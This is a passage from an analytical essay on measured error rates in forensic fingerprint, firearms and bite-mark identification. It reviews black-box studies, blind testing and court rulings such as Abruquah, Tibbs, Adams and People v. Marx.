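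The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of different-source prints that they had judged good enough to identify, or about 0.1 percent. PCAST left out 455 inconclusive answers, which raised the rate to 6 in 3,628, or 1 in 604. The upper bound is 1 in 306, a rate that would produce about 12 false identifications on average in 3,628 comparisons.

Missed matches were much more common than false ones. Examiners wrongly excluded the true source in 7.5 percent of same-source comparisons, and 85 percent of examiners did so at least once. PCAST gave the method's sensitivity as 92.5 percent, but this seems to be a mistake, because that figure is the share of same-source comparisons that examiners did not wrongly exclude, including the inconclusive ones. The proportions that Ulery and colleagues report imply that examiners identified the source in about 62 percent of same-source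 comparisons, or about 89 percent of those in which they reached a conclusion.

The second study came from the Miami-Dade police laboratory. Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, tested 109 examiners on 80 latent prints. The examiners compared each latent print with the finger and palm prints of three people and recorded which finger or palm had made it, or that none had. They made 42 false identifications. The study reported a rate of 3.0 percent, which counts inconclusive answers, while PCAST used 4.2 percent, which excludes them.

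| Study | False positives among conclusive answers | Estimated rate | Upper 95 percent bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17 percent (1 in 604) | 0.33 percent (1 in 306) |
| Miami-Dade | 42 of 995 | 4.2 percent (1 in 24) | 5.4 percent (1 in 18) |
| Miami-Dade without apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 0.7 percent (1 in 137) | 1.4 percent (1 in 73) |

The Miami-Dade study found a higher error rate than the FBI study, even though its researchers had not picked look-alikes from a large database. Much of the difference may come from the answer sheets. Pacheco and colleagues thought that 35 of the 42 errors were probably clerical, though they could not be certain. In some of these, the examiner had chosen the right person but written down the wrong finger or hand, and in others, the right finger but the wrong person. Examiners in the FBI study could not make this kind of mistake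 because the software showed them one pair at a time.

PCAST kept the 35 errors in its main figure, following its rule against changing an analysis after seeing the results. A slip that puts the wrong person's name in a report could lead to a wrongful conviction, but writing "left index" for "right index" would still identify the right person. When the true source was among the three people, the study also counted wrong-finger answers as different-source errors but correct answers as same-source results. The 4.2 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often an examiner would accuse the wrong person, and 0.7 percent may understate it.

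The Justice Department doubted that the FBI's error rate could be as high as Miami-Dade's, because the FBI's verification procedures would have caught so many errors. It proposed multiplying the two examiners' error rates, which on the FBI study's figures would make a verified false identification rarer than one in 300,000. This calculation assumes that the examiners' errors are independent, but a misleading pair of prints may fool both. Ulery and colleagues tested this assumption for missed matches. If errors were independent, two examiners would have excluded the same true source about 0.3 percent of the time, but the data implied 0.85 percent.

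Verification seems to help catch false identifications. No two examiners in the FBI study made the same false identification, and in the Miami-Dade study, none of the 15 verification answers on false identifications agreed with them. But when the Miami-Dade researchers told examiners that two colleagues had already reached a conclusion, examiners endorsed a false identification in 3 of 85 answers.

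### Later studies and prints from database searches

By the 2020s the FBI's database was larger and its search software better, so searches could return more convincing look-alikes. The FBI Laboratory and Noblis, the nonprofit that had run the first study with the bureau, gave this as a reason to repeat the test (FBI Laboratory and Noblis, 2023). *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Each of 156 examiners received 80 different-source pairs and 20 same-source pairs, with known prints that came from searches of the current system. The examiners did not know these proportions (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*).

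Of 11,394 answers on different-source pairs, 0.2 percent were false identifications, or about 0.3 percent of the conclusive answers. The study produced no evidence that the larger database had raised the rate. But one examiner made most of the errors. If 0.2 percent means roughly 20 false identifications, that examiner was wrong on more than one in ten of the different-source pairs, while the others were wrong on fewer than one in a thousand, so the average describes neither that examiner nor the others very well. A defendant would want to know which kind of examiner had handled the case, but that cannot be learned from a study with anonymous participants.

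A similar study of palm prints, summarized in the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022*, tested 226 examiners and found a false positive rate of 0.7 percent and a false negative rate of 9.5 percent. A later reanalysis, *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, draws attention to the missing answers. Another 102 examiners had enrolled but returned nothing. If weaker examiners were more likely to drop out, or to skip the hard pairs, the reported rates are too low.

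Rates are much higher on some difficult material. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, cite tests on close non-matches, meaning very similar prints from different people, in which false positives exceeded 15 percent. They also dispute PCAST's conclusion that fingerprint comparison is foundationally valid. They argue that ACE-V leaves so much unspecified that black-box studies measure the error rate of an unknown mixture of personal methods, not of a single method that others could identify and repeat. This seems right as a criticism of calling ACE-V a "method," but a jury can still learn something from how often trained examiners are wrong.

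The best current estimate is that examiners who volunteer for a test make false identifications in well under 1 percent of conclusive comparisons, even with prints from large databases. Much of the evidence comes from the FBI and Noblis. Nobody has a comparable figure for casework, where examiners may know about a confession or a colleague's opinion, but errors do occur there. Cole and Schamp (2026), in *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases*, examined 218 American exonerations with fingerprint evidence and found 12 that involved erroneous identifications. In one, Lana Canen was convicted of murder in Indiana in 2005 after a detective wrongly matched her print to one on a tub of pill bottles, and was not cleared until 2012. These cases can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many correct identifications examiners made in casework. In 53 of the other exonerations, examiners had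 consistently excluded the defendant and the jury convicted anyway.

### What the measurements changed in court

Courts admitted fingerprint examiners' testimony before 2011 and still do, so for fingerprints the black-box studies mostly gave them better grounds for a result they had already reached. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) observes that when lawyers challenge an error rate in any forensic discipline, judges nearly always find it low enough to favor admission, often citing black-box studies as the reason. The *Mitchell* court's guess that the fingerprint error rate was very low looks roughly right for most examiners under test conditions, though the evidence it had could not have shown this.

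The larger change has been in what examiners may say. Testimony rules that the Justice Department adopted in 2018 bar its examiners from claiming that the method is infallible or has a zero error rate, or that a print came from one person to the exclusion of everyone else. The rules do not require examiners to volunteer a measured error rate. PCAST had recommended telling jurors the upper bounds from both studies, that no other properly designed studies existed, and that the rate might be higher in real cases because the examiners in the studies had known they were being tested.

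The defense often has to raise these figures itself. In *United States v. Bonds* (2019), a bank robbery case, the trial judge let the defense question the FBI's examiner about errors in the method but not about Brandon Mayfield. The Seventh Circuit affirmed because other examiners had made the mistake in Mayfield's case.

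## Firearms identification and the dispute over what counts as an error

Firearms examiners call so many comparisons inconclusive that the same results can give an error rate of 1 percent or 35 percent, depending on how one counts those answers. In the fingerprint studies, leaving out inconclusive answers changed the error rates only modestly. Judges used to admit firearms testimony almost without question. Since about 2009, lawyers have disputed firearms error rates in many courts, and many judges have let examiners testify but limited what they may claim.

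### How examiners link a bullet to a gun

When a gun fires, its metal parts leave marks on the softer bullet and on the cartridge case, the shell that held the powder. An examiner fires test shots from the suspect's gun and views the bullets and cases beside those from the crime scene under a comparison microscope. In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, a murder appeal, Fader (2023) explained for Maryland's highest court that the marks fall into three groups. Class characteristics, such as the number and twist of the grooves in the barrel, are the same on every gun of a model. Subclass characteristics are the same on guns from one batch, for example because a flawed cutting tool marked all their barrels. Individual characteristics are random imperfections that examiners believe to be unique to one gun.

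Subclass marks, which guns from the same batch can share, are the main source of possible false identifications. An examiner who mistakes them for individual marks may tie a bullet to the suspect's gun when another gun from the batch fired it. According to a warning quoted in The Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2026), a batch may number in the thousands. In 2007 Gene Rivera reported "alarming similarities" between the marks of two Smith & Wesson pistols that had gone to the same retailer on the same date. Examiners testify that they are trained to avoid this mistake, but there is no published standard for distinguishing the two kinds of mark.

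The leading method comes from the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the examiners' professional body. An examiner may report an identification when the marks show "sufficient agreement." Agreement is sufficient when it exceeds the best agreement known between marks from different guns and resembles the agreement known between marks from the same gun. The chance that another gun made the mark should then be so remote as to be "a practical impossibility."

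AFTE does not quantify that best agreement, so each examiner judges it from experience. In effect, examiners may declare a match when the marks agree as much as they think matching marks should. PCAST called the method circular, and AFTE acknowledges that the judgment is subjective. Scott McVeigh, the prosecution's examiner in *Abruquah*, could not give the smallest number of matching marks he had ever based an identification on, and would not say whether it had been as low as two.

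An examiner who cannot decide may report one of three grades of inconclusive. Grade A means some agreement but not enough to identify the gun, grade B means neither agreement nor disagreement, and grade C means some disagreement but not enough to eliminate the gun.

### Studies with a match for every bullet

For years, examiners defended their work with studies that reported almost no errors. In one of the largest, James Hamby and colleagues sent 697 examiners test sets of bullets from ten Ruger pistol barrels that the factory had rifled one after another. The examiners had to assign each unknown bullet to one of the ten barrels. They assigned 10,447 of the 10,455 unknown bullets correctly, reached no conclusion on eight and assigned none to the wrong barrel.

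This is a closed-set design: the true source of every unknown bullet is in the set and the examiners know it, so they need only pick the most similar candidate. In casework the right gun may be missing, so the examiner must also decide whether the most similar gun is similar enough. A closed set also lets examiners work by elimination. Someone who is sure of nine barrels can infer the tenth, so the answers are not independent.

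PCAST compared the two kinds of design. In the closed-set studies it reviewed, examiners made 2 false positives in roughly 10,200 answers. A Miami-Dade firearms study (separate from the fingerprint study in the same county) was partly open, since 2 of its 15 unknown samples came from guns that were not in the set. Examiners gave 330 answers on those samples: 188 eliminations, 138 inconclusives and 4 false identifications. The error rate was therefore 4 in 192 conclusive answers, or 2.1 percent, about a hundred times the closed-set rate. Four errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the upper bound on the rate is just under 5 percent, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large.

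Closed-set studies still have some value as evidence. Justice Gould, dissenting in *Abruquah*, calculated that a person guessing at random would match ten bullets to ten barrels correctly once in 3,628,800 attempts. Examiners who routinely match all ten must be using real information from the marks. The majority agreed that barrels leave distinctive marks and that examiners can recognize them when subclass marks play no part. But choosing the best of ten candidates is a different task from rejecting a wrong gun, and a defendant needs to know how often examiners fail at the second task.

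### The first Ames study

In 2014, David Baldwin and colleagues at the Ames Laboratory, part of the Department of Energy, reported the only study that PCAST considered properly designed. They fired cartridge cases from 25 new handguns of one model and sent 15 sets to each of 218 examiners. Each set held one unknown case and three known cases from a single gun. That gun had fired the unknown case in five of the sets but not in the other ten. Each set was a separate problem, so examiners could not find matches by elimination.

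| True answer | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

The examiners were very good at recognizing the right gun. When the gun was the wrong one, they identified it 22 times and reached no conclusion 735 times, or in about a third of the comparisons. The false positive rate depends on how one counts those inconclusive answers.

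| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable answers | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0 percent |
| Leave them out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5 percent |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8 percent |

Baldwin and colleagues used the first method, reasoning that "inconclusive" is the only correct answer when a cartridge case has too few marks to include or exclude a gun. A statistical argument based on the Bayes factor also supports this method. With every answer counted, the sensitivity is 98.6 percent and the false positive rate is 1.0 percent, which gives a factor of about 98. Without the inconclusives, the rates are 99.6 and 1.5 percent, and the factor falls to about 65. The higher factor is correct for a juror who knows only that the examiner reported a match, because examiners reached conclusions more often when the gun was the right one, and leaving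 out the inconclusives discards that information.

Under the first method, examiners can lower the error rate by answering "inconclusive" whenever a comparison looks difficult. PCAST's rule of counting only conclusive answers removes part of this advantage. Gould adopted the same rule because the court had to decide how far to trust an examiner who declares a match. David Faigman, a law school dean who testified for the defense in *Abruquah*, called the rule "completely crazy." That seems unfair, since the rule raises the reported error rate and fits the situation a jury faces. It does not solve the problem, however, because examiners who avoid hard comparisons in a test also avoid the errors they might have made on them.

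Faigman wanted to count every inconclusive as an error. The researchers knew whether each pair came from the same gun, so in his view "I don't know" was a wrong answer, as it would be on a true-or-false exam. Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly says in *Rifling Through the Evidence*, an article on the dispute in the magazine Undark, that a student who answered "inconclusive" to exam questions would not get credit.

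The exam comparison works for measuring skill, but it does not work well for false positives, because an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has not matched the gun to the cartridge. The 34.8 percent figure measures how often examiners failed to clear a gun that had not fired the cartridge. That is useful to know, but it should not be called a false positive rate.

The choice of method would matter less if examiners answered "inconclusive" equally often in tests and in casework. If examiners in real cases reported only 53 of those 735 comparisons, about 7 percent, as matches, the error rate among conclusive answers would exceed PCAST's ceiling of 5 percent. A study cannot rule out a shift of that size when its volunteers know they are being tested.

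The errors were also concentrated, with five of the 218 examiners making 20 of the 22 false identifications. Each examiner had ten different-gun sets, so these five were wrong on about 40 percent of theirs, while the other 213 made two mistakes in total, or roughly 1 in 1,000. PCAST's upper bound for the study, 1 in 46, is too low when errors cluster like this. As with the fingerprint examiners, a defendant cannot learn from an anonymous study which group the examiner in the case resembles.

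### The second Ames study

PCAST had said that firearms comparison needed a second suitable study. Stanley Bajic and colleagues, working with the FBI, reported one in 2020, and Keith Monson, Erich Smith and Eugene Peters published its results on repeatability and reproducibility in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* in 2023. The study enrolled 173 examiners and gave each of them 15 sets of bullets and 15 sets of cartridge cases in each of three rounds. The first round measured accuracy. In the second, the examiners unknowingly received the same sets again, and in the third they received sets that another examiner had already judged.

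In the first round, examiners made 20 false identifications in 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns. They called 1,861 of these comparisons inconclusive and correctly eliminated the gun in 961. The error rate is 0.7 percent if inconclusive answers count as correct, 2.0 percent if they are left out and 66 percent if they count as errors. The upper bound on the 2.0 percent figure is about 3 percent if the trials were independent. For cartridge cases, false identifications made up 0.9 percent of all answers.

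The second study confirmed the first on the measure that PCAST preferred, and both results were below 5 percent. The second study's results on consistency were much less reassuring. The table shows how often a second examination of the same set produced the same answer, with the three grades of inconclusive counted separately.

| Comparison | Same examiner | Different examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 79.0 percent | 67.8 percent |
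| Bullets, different guns | 64.7 percent | 30.9 percent |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 75.6 percent | 63.6 percent |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 62.2 percent | 40.3 percent |

Bajic and colleagues viewed these figures favorably because agreement was higher than they had expected. Fader pointed out that their expected level came from the overall pattern of first-round answers, so the comparison showed only that examiners agreed more often than they would by chance.

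Gould thought the overall percentages were the wrong measure, because agreement is desirable only if the first answer was right, and a shift from one grade of inconclusive to another harms nobody. Among bullets from the same gun, examiners repeated 665 of 742 correct identifications (90 percent) and turned only eight into false eliminations. Gould's argument holds up well for these identifications but is weaker for bullets from different guns. For those, a second examiner agreed with the first on only 49 percent of bullet sets, even after the researchers grouped grade A with identifications and grade C with eliminations.

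The disagreement also casts doubt on verification, in which a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. Hamby testified for the prosecution that in decades of work at several laboratories he had never known a second examiner to reach a different conclusion. But second examiners in casework know the first conclusion, so verification that never finds a disagreement is probably not an independent check. In the study, second examiners did not know the first conclusion, and they often disagreed with it.

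Results also varied by gun brand. Examiners correctly identified 89.7 percent of same-gun bullet sets from Beretta pistols but only 56.6 percent of those from Rugers. They correctly eliminated 38.7 percent of different-gun sets from Berettas and 21.7 percent from Rugers. An error rate from one brand may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another, and *Joiner* allows a judge to reject an opinion because of this kind of gap between it and the data.

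### The blind tests in Houston

Blind tests can show whether examiners behave the same way in casework as in tests they know they are taking. The Houston Forensic Science Center has run blind tests since 2015 under its director, Peter Stout. Examiners who spotted a mock case earned a gift card, and those who wrongly suspected a real one owed Stout a dollar. One examiner recognized a test because the gun smelled too old for the supposed crime.

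In 2025 Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, published an analysis of the Houston results with Stout and others. Undark reports that they found examiners who realized they were handling a test were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive." An earlier survey by Scurich and colleagues suggested that examiners call about 20 percent of their real cases inconclusive, while in some studies the proportion exceeded 50 percent. These results suggest that examiners are more cautious when they know someone is scoring them.

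The sample was small, with only three of 11 examiners detecting the mock samples, both for bullets and for cartridge cases. The study also did not randomly assign which examiners knew they were being tested. Mock evidence that is easy to spot may be unusual in ways that also make it hard to compare, which could explain part of the difference. Stout, a coauthor, warned that results from one laboratory may not apply to the roughly 900 examiners he estimates work nationwide.

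Others disputed the findings more sharply. Max Guyll, a psychologist at Arizona State University, wrote to Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, complained that the paper had quoted his testimony without important context, and thought that setting national studies with specific protocols beside one laboratory's tests was "comparing apples to oranges." Michael Peat, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, told Undark that the journal had opened an investigation after people raised concerns. Scurich said that the criticisms did not amount to much. Neither Guyll nor Weller explained the technical objections on the record, so they are hard to weigh.

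On the other side, Itiel Dror, who ran the fingerprint experiment based on the Mayfield error, wrote that the Houston data refute "the validity of the entire enterprise" of black-box studies as researchers have run them so far. This goes too far, because the data show how often examiners reach a conclusion but not how often the extra conclusions in casework are wrong. Some of them are presumably correct eliminations. The finding does undermine the assumption that an error rate from an open test applies unchanged to real cases, which was already the weakest step in the argument for admission.

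Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 validation studies and judged them too flawed to be valid. Cuellar concludes that the true error rate is unknown and could be close to the published one or very far from it. Alicia Carriquiry, a statistician at Iowa State University, agrees that "we don't know error rates" but rejects the label of junk science. Carriquiry considers the marks informative and sees the problem as reliance on examiners' visual judgment, and thinks high-resolution microscopes with proper statistical methods can use the marks well.

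### Tibbs and Abruquah

Two rulings took these criticisms further than most. *United States v. Tibbs* (2019) was a murder case in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia. Police had found a cartridge case at the scene, and an examiner was ready to testify that a discarded pistol had fired it. Judge Edelman heard several experts, reviewed the studies and found too little evidence that examiners can reliably make such identifications. He ruled that the examiner could say, at most, that the pistol "cannot be excluded" as the source.

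*Judging Firearms Evidence*, a law review article by Garrett, Tucker and Scurich, one of whom testified as an expert in *Tibbs*, also describes a later case before the same judge. The city's crime laboratory had reported that one gun fired the cartridge cases found at two killings. Outside examiners, asked by prosecutors to check, concluded that there had been two guns, and the laboratory's own examiners agreed after looking again. Their managers then met with them, and the laboratory reported "inconclusive" instead. Auditors found that the managers had acted to conceal the error, and the laboratory lost its accreditation. The inconclusive report hid a false identification that verification had not caught, though in other cases such a report may be an honest statement of doubt.

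*Abruquah* arose from the 2012 shooting of Ivan Aguirre-Herrera in Maryland. Police recovered bullets from his body and bedroom, and his roommate, Kobina Abruquah, owned a Taurus revolver. McVeigh, the firearms examiner, told the jury that four bullets and a fragment had come from that revolver. The trial judge had barred him from claiming scientific certainty, but he gave the identification without qualification. After Maryland adopted the *Daubert* approach in 2020, the judge reconsidered the evidence and admitted it again. The judge counted the error-rate factor in favor of admission because nobody disputed that examiners' work had a known or potential rate of error.

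The state's highest court reversed by four votes to three in June 2023. Fader called the low false positive rate "by far the most persuasive piece of evidence" for admission, but concluded that the prosecution had not shown it to be reliable, particularly for casework. The participants knew they were in a study, and nobody had shown that examiners answer "inconclusive" as often in real cases. The results differed widely between brands, and the record contained almost no evidence of where a Taurus would fall. Neither Ames study had gone through peer review when the trial judge ruled. Under the decision, an expert could tell the jury that the marks on the bullets were consistent with those from Abruquah's revolver, but not that the revolver had fired them. The court ordered a new trial because McVeigh's testimony was the only direct evidence connecting the gun to the killing.

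Fader also calculated that counting the grade A inconclusives as false matches would raise the rate for bullets in the second Ames study from 0.7 percent to 10.13 percent. Gould objected that an examiner who chooses grade A has declined to declare a match, and that nothing in the record showed that examiners were less careful about false matches in real cases. The examiners' written instructions did not include how the researchers would score inconclusives, and the results were anonymous, so the examiners had little reason to protect themselves. Using PCAST's method, Gould arrived at 1.5 and 2.0 percent for the two studies, both under PCAST's ceiling.

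Gould's argument about the arithmetic is more convincing, because the 10 percent figure is a worst case that no evidence supports. Fader's stronger point is that the side offering the testimony must show that the studies describe the work in the case, and the prosecution had no evidence from casework.

Justice Hotten, joined by Justice Eaves, dissented on a different ground. They argued that the majority should have deferred to the trial judge, who had held hearings over several days and considered every factor. In their view, doubts about accuracy affected the weight of the evidence, which was for the jury to decide. Gould added that the majority had not told trial judges what error rate, or what level of agreement between examiners, would be good enough. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to *Daubert*. Gould also noted that, under the majority's ruling, an innocent defendant's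 expert could not testify that another suspect's gun had fired the fatal bullet.

### Admitting the method and limiting the words

Few judges have excluded firearms testimony altogether. Skeptical judges have usually limited how examiners phrase their conclusions. Garrett, Tucker and Scurich collected more than 300 rulings on the testimony, spanning over a century, and more than half date from 2009 or later. In 2009, 16 years after *Daubert*, the National Research Council questioned the foundations of the field. The collection consists mainly of published appellate opinions, so it leaves out judges who admitted the testimony without writing an opinion.

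Courts have restricted firearms examiners to weaker claims over time. In 2007 a federal judge in Georgia allowed an expert to claim "a 100% degree of certainty." In 2008 Judge Jed Rakoff in New York allowed "more likely than not." In 2010, on the recommendation of Paul Grimm, then a magistrate judge, a federal court in Maryland allowed an examiner to declare a match without stating any degree of certainty. In 2018, after reading the PCAST report, Grimm let McVeigh, the examiner from *Abruquah*, say only that the marks were consistent. In 2019 a federal judge in Brooklyn chose "cannot be excluded."

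Many courts still admit the identification itself. In *United States v. Brown* (2020), the Seventh Circuit had PCAST's findings before it and affirmed the admission of testimony that cartridge cases from different places matched. The Ninth Circuit had affirmed the admission of similar testimony in 2017. In *The People of the State of Colorado v. Michael A. Garror* (2023), a Denver District Court judge held a hearing on the method's reliability and then refused to exclude or limit the examiner's opinion.

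Limiting the words examiners may use deals with exaggeration, which was one of the concerns behind the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. But the jury still does not learn how often the method is wrong, and the weaker phrases have error rates of their own. If an examiner may say "cannot be excluded" whenever the answer is not an elimination, the phrase covers every inconclusive. In the second Ames study, examiners did not exclude 97 percent of the guns that had fired the bullets, or 66 percent of the guns that had not. Taken at face value, the phrase therefore multiplies the odds of a match by only about 1.5. The high error rates that come from counting inconclusives as errors properly apply to this particular statement, because they describe how weak it is.

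An examiner whom a court has ordered to say "cannot exclude," however, may have made an identification, which in the same study multiplied the odds by about 109. The jury then hears words that conceal a much stronger result, or it may sense that the examiner means more and give the phrase extra weight. In 2020 Garrett, Scurich and another colleague found that "cannot exclude" wording influenced mock jurors' verdicts, but Garrett, Tucker and Scurich doubt that limits on wording tell jurors enough about the method. PCAST recommended that examiners state the false positive rate and the sensitivity, which would at least give jurors some measure of the method's accuracy.

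### Oregon and Colorado

The Oregon Court of Appeals has gone further than limiting how examiners word their conclusions. In *State v. Adams* (Egan, 2025), it reversed convictions for unlawful use of a weapon and criminal mischief because the trial judge had admitted, as scientific evidence, an examiner's opinion that a gun from the defendant's home had fired cartridge cases found at the scene of a shooting. The court objected that the "sufficient agreement" standard was defined only by the examiners' "own personal identification criteria," as quoted in Techdirt's *Oregon Appeals Court Says Bullet Cartridge Matching Is Just More Junk Science*. The testimony therefore had an "aura of reliability" that its scientific basis did not justify, according to Trellis' legal news report *Oregon Court Ruling Questions Reliability of Gun Casing Forensics*.

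The court reasoned that several examiners could reach the same conclusion by different, unspoken personal methods. Quigley-McBride and Blackall made a similar objection to fingerprint comparison. If the objection is correct, even a low error rate in a good black-box study might not make the testimony admissible. PCAST took the opposite position.

Other panels have followed *Adams*. In one murder case the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) treated it as having resolved the question, and in another appeal the court ordered a new trial without the identification evidence. At the state's request, the Oregon Supreme Court agreed in 2025 to review *Adams*. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the Innocence Project and its allies filed in Colorado, still listed the case as under review in May 2026.

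That brief supports Ramon Rodriguez-Ortiz, who is serving a 102-year sentence. A Denver police examiner had told the jury that a particular gun fired two bullets found at two crime scenes. According to the brief, the trial judge canceled a hearing on the method's reliability and relied on two Colorado rulings that predated the most important scientific criticism. According to Colorado Lawyer's summary, *People v. Rodriguez-Ortiz*, the defense argued on appeal that the analysis was unscientific and that the judge should have held the hearing. The appeals court upheld the admission of the testimony, citing the many courts that had accepted the method's principles.

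On February 9, 2026, the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) agreed to hear this case and a second one, *Alvarado-Vasquez v. People*. In the first, the justices will decide whether firearm toolmark analysis is admissible under Colorado's version of Rule 702. The state's test is flexible, like *Daubert*, and its factors include how often a technique errs and what type of error it makes. In the second, they will decide whether the evidence is admissible if the trial judge finds the underlying principles reasonably reliable and the other requirements are met. That answer could determine how much the Ames studies matter in Colorado, since a judge might accept the principle that guns leave distinctive marks without asking how often examiners misread them. The court's *Case Opinions* page, which lists decisions through November 23, 2026, includes neither case.

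## Bite marks, admitted without a measured error rate

The Colorado justices have not yet decided whether a judge may accept the principle behind firearms evidence without asking how often examiners are wrong. Courts have accepted bite-mark evidence in much the same way for half a century. Fingerprint and firearms examiners eventually took part in studies that produced error rates, which lawyers still dispute, but nobody has established an error rate for bite marks.

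A forensic dentist, or odontologist, usually claims in court that an injury is a human bite and that a particular person's teeth made it. Either claim can be wrong. Belt buckles, shoe soles and defibrillators can leave injuries that resemble bites, and if the mark is not a bite, the suspect's teeth did not make it, however well they seem to fit. To make the comparison, the dentist typically traces the biting edges of the suspect's teeth onto a transparent sheet and lays it over a photograph of the wound, or does the same on a computer.

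Identifying a dead body from its teeth is much easier than identifying a biter from a bite mark, because the dentist can compare the whole mouth with dental records. A bite mark usually shows only the front teeth, and skin stretches, swells and heals.

### People v. Marx

The leading precedent is the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Marx* (1975). Lovey Benovsky, an elderly woman, was strangled in February 1974, and the coroner thought a cut on her nose was a bite mark. Walter Marx, who rented a room from her at weekends, spent about 40 days in jail rather than let a dentist take a cast of his teeth. By the time he agreed, Benovsky's family had buried her in Texas. Investigators exhumed the body and took casts of the wound seven weeks after her death. Three dentists testified that Marx's teeth had made the mark, citing 17 characteristics. A judge sitting without a jury convicted him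 of voluntary manslaughter.

The appeals court acknowledged that there was "no established science of identifying persons from bite marks" and no evidence of systematic experiments. One of the dentists, Gerald Vale, had used the casts to "bite" an investigating officer's arm and nose, with the officer's consent. California followed the *Frye* test, so the lack of an established science should have been a serious obstacle, but the court held that general acceptance was not decisive. It reasoned that *Frye* protects against experts whose claims a judge or jury must take on faith, as with a polygraph. Here the trial judge could look at the photographs, models and X-rays and see whether the wound matched the irregularities in Marx's teeth.

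The judge could see from the exhibits that the teeth resembled the wound, but not how many other people's teeth would have fitted it just as well.

Two facts about the case might have limited its influence. The bite was exceptional. Another of the dentists expected it to rank among the deepest recorded in human skin, and Vale had refused to testify about earlier marks because they were not detailed enough. The trial judge also gave the dentists' opinions only some weight, remarking that the bite mark alone might have left a reasonable doubt.

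### How one ruling became a rule

Bite-mark testimony spread after *Marx*. In 1976 an Illinois appeals court upheld a murder conviction in *People v. Milone*, although defense dentists had testified that Milone's teeth did not fit the mark and that the injury might not be a bite. By 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988), professional guidelines gave dentists a points system for scoring similarities and let them testify "to a medical and dental certainty" that a suspect had made a mark. Vale, who had turned down every case before *Marx*, estimated that he had testified in 46 by then.

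*Bitemark Case Law* (2014), compiled by a critic of the field, excerpts 25 appellate decisions, starting with *Marx*, that rejected challenges to bite mark evidence. Because the list is selective, it cannot show how often trial judges excluded such evidence. But in *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again*, Morgan (2024) wrote that *Marx* was still a precedent and that no American court had ruled bite marks inadmissible.

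Appellate deference helps explain this record. The *Marx* court treated general acceptance as mainly a question of fact for the trial judge, whom an appeals court should overrule only for an abuse of discretion. *Joiner* later set the same standard for federal courts. An appeals court that affirms under this standard has decided only that the trial judge's ruling was reasonable. The next trial judge can still cite the decision as if the appeals court had found the method reliable, and after enough citations the party offering the evidence no longer has to produce any data.

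A Michigan appeals court held in 1989 that bite-mark evidence had gained general acceptance, 14 years after the California court had said there was no established science. The dentist who testified most often in Michigan was later discredited, partly because his probability figures were flawed, according to *Bite-Mark Evidence*, the Michigan Courts' guide for judges.

*Daubert* told judges to consider the error rate, which might have forced courts to address the lack of one for bite marks. But the same opinion describes cross-examination and contrary evidence as the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence." A judge who relies on that passage can treat a missing error rate as a question of weight and leave it to the jury. This works poorly for bite marks. A defense lawyer can get the dentist to admit that nobody has measured the rate, but jurors still can't know how much to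 discount the testimony, and the exhibits can be very persuasive. At Keith Harward's trial, the dentist's explanation of how Harward's teeth had made a bite led even Harward's own family to doubt his innocence. DNA identified the real perpetrator more than three decades later.

### What researchers found

The best-known test of the first claim, that an injury is a human bite, measured agreement among dentists, not accuracy. Freeman and Pretty (2015), in *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, asked dentists certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology (ABFO) to judge photographs of 100 injuries, some suspected bites and some not, without any information about the cases. The dentists first decided whether they could give an opinion, then whether the injury was a human bite, suggestive of one, or not one. If they called it a bite, they also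 said whether they could see the dental arches and individual tooth marks. Of 103 dentists contacted, 39 finished all 100.

*Bitemark Analysis*, a review by Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2022) for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that at least 90 percent of the dentists agreed across the three questions in only 8 of the 100 cases.

Nobody knew for certain what had caused the injuries, so the study could not measure a false positive rate. It can still show that some answers must be wrong. If 39 dentists split 26 to 13 on whether a mark is a human bite, at least 13 of them are mistaken. The 8 percent figure probably makes the disagreement look worse than it was, because it required agreement on three questions at once, and a dentist who calls a mark "suggestive" has not flatly contradicted a colleague who calls it a bite. Forensic dentists have disputed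 the study, but as of 2018 nobody had repeated it rigorously.

Sauerwein and colleagues considered more than 400 sources and found that the data did not support any of the three premises of bite mark analysis: that the pattern of a person's front teeth is unique, that skin records the pattern accurately, and that examiners can interpret the result reliably.

The evidence that everyone's teeth are unique came largely from a 1984 study of 397 bites in wax by Rawson and colleagues. They calculated that the lower teeth alone could be positioned in about six trillion ways, but they did not check whether the positions of neighboring teeth are related. A team led by Mary Bush repeated the analysis in 2011 with 344 dental casts and found similar sets of teeth more often than Rawson had. Even if everyone's teeth were unique, a bruise might not show the differences.

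Skin may be the bigger problem because it distorts bite marks. In one experiment, researchers pressed dental stamps onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers who held their arms in different positions, and the widths of the tooth marks were off by as much as 54 percent. In another, Bush and colleagues made repeated bites in cadaver skin with a single set of teeth, and no two marks looked the same.

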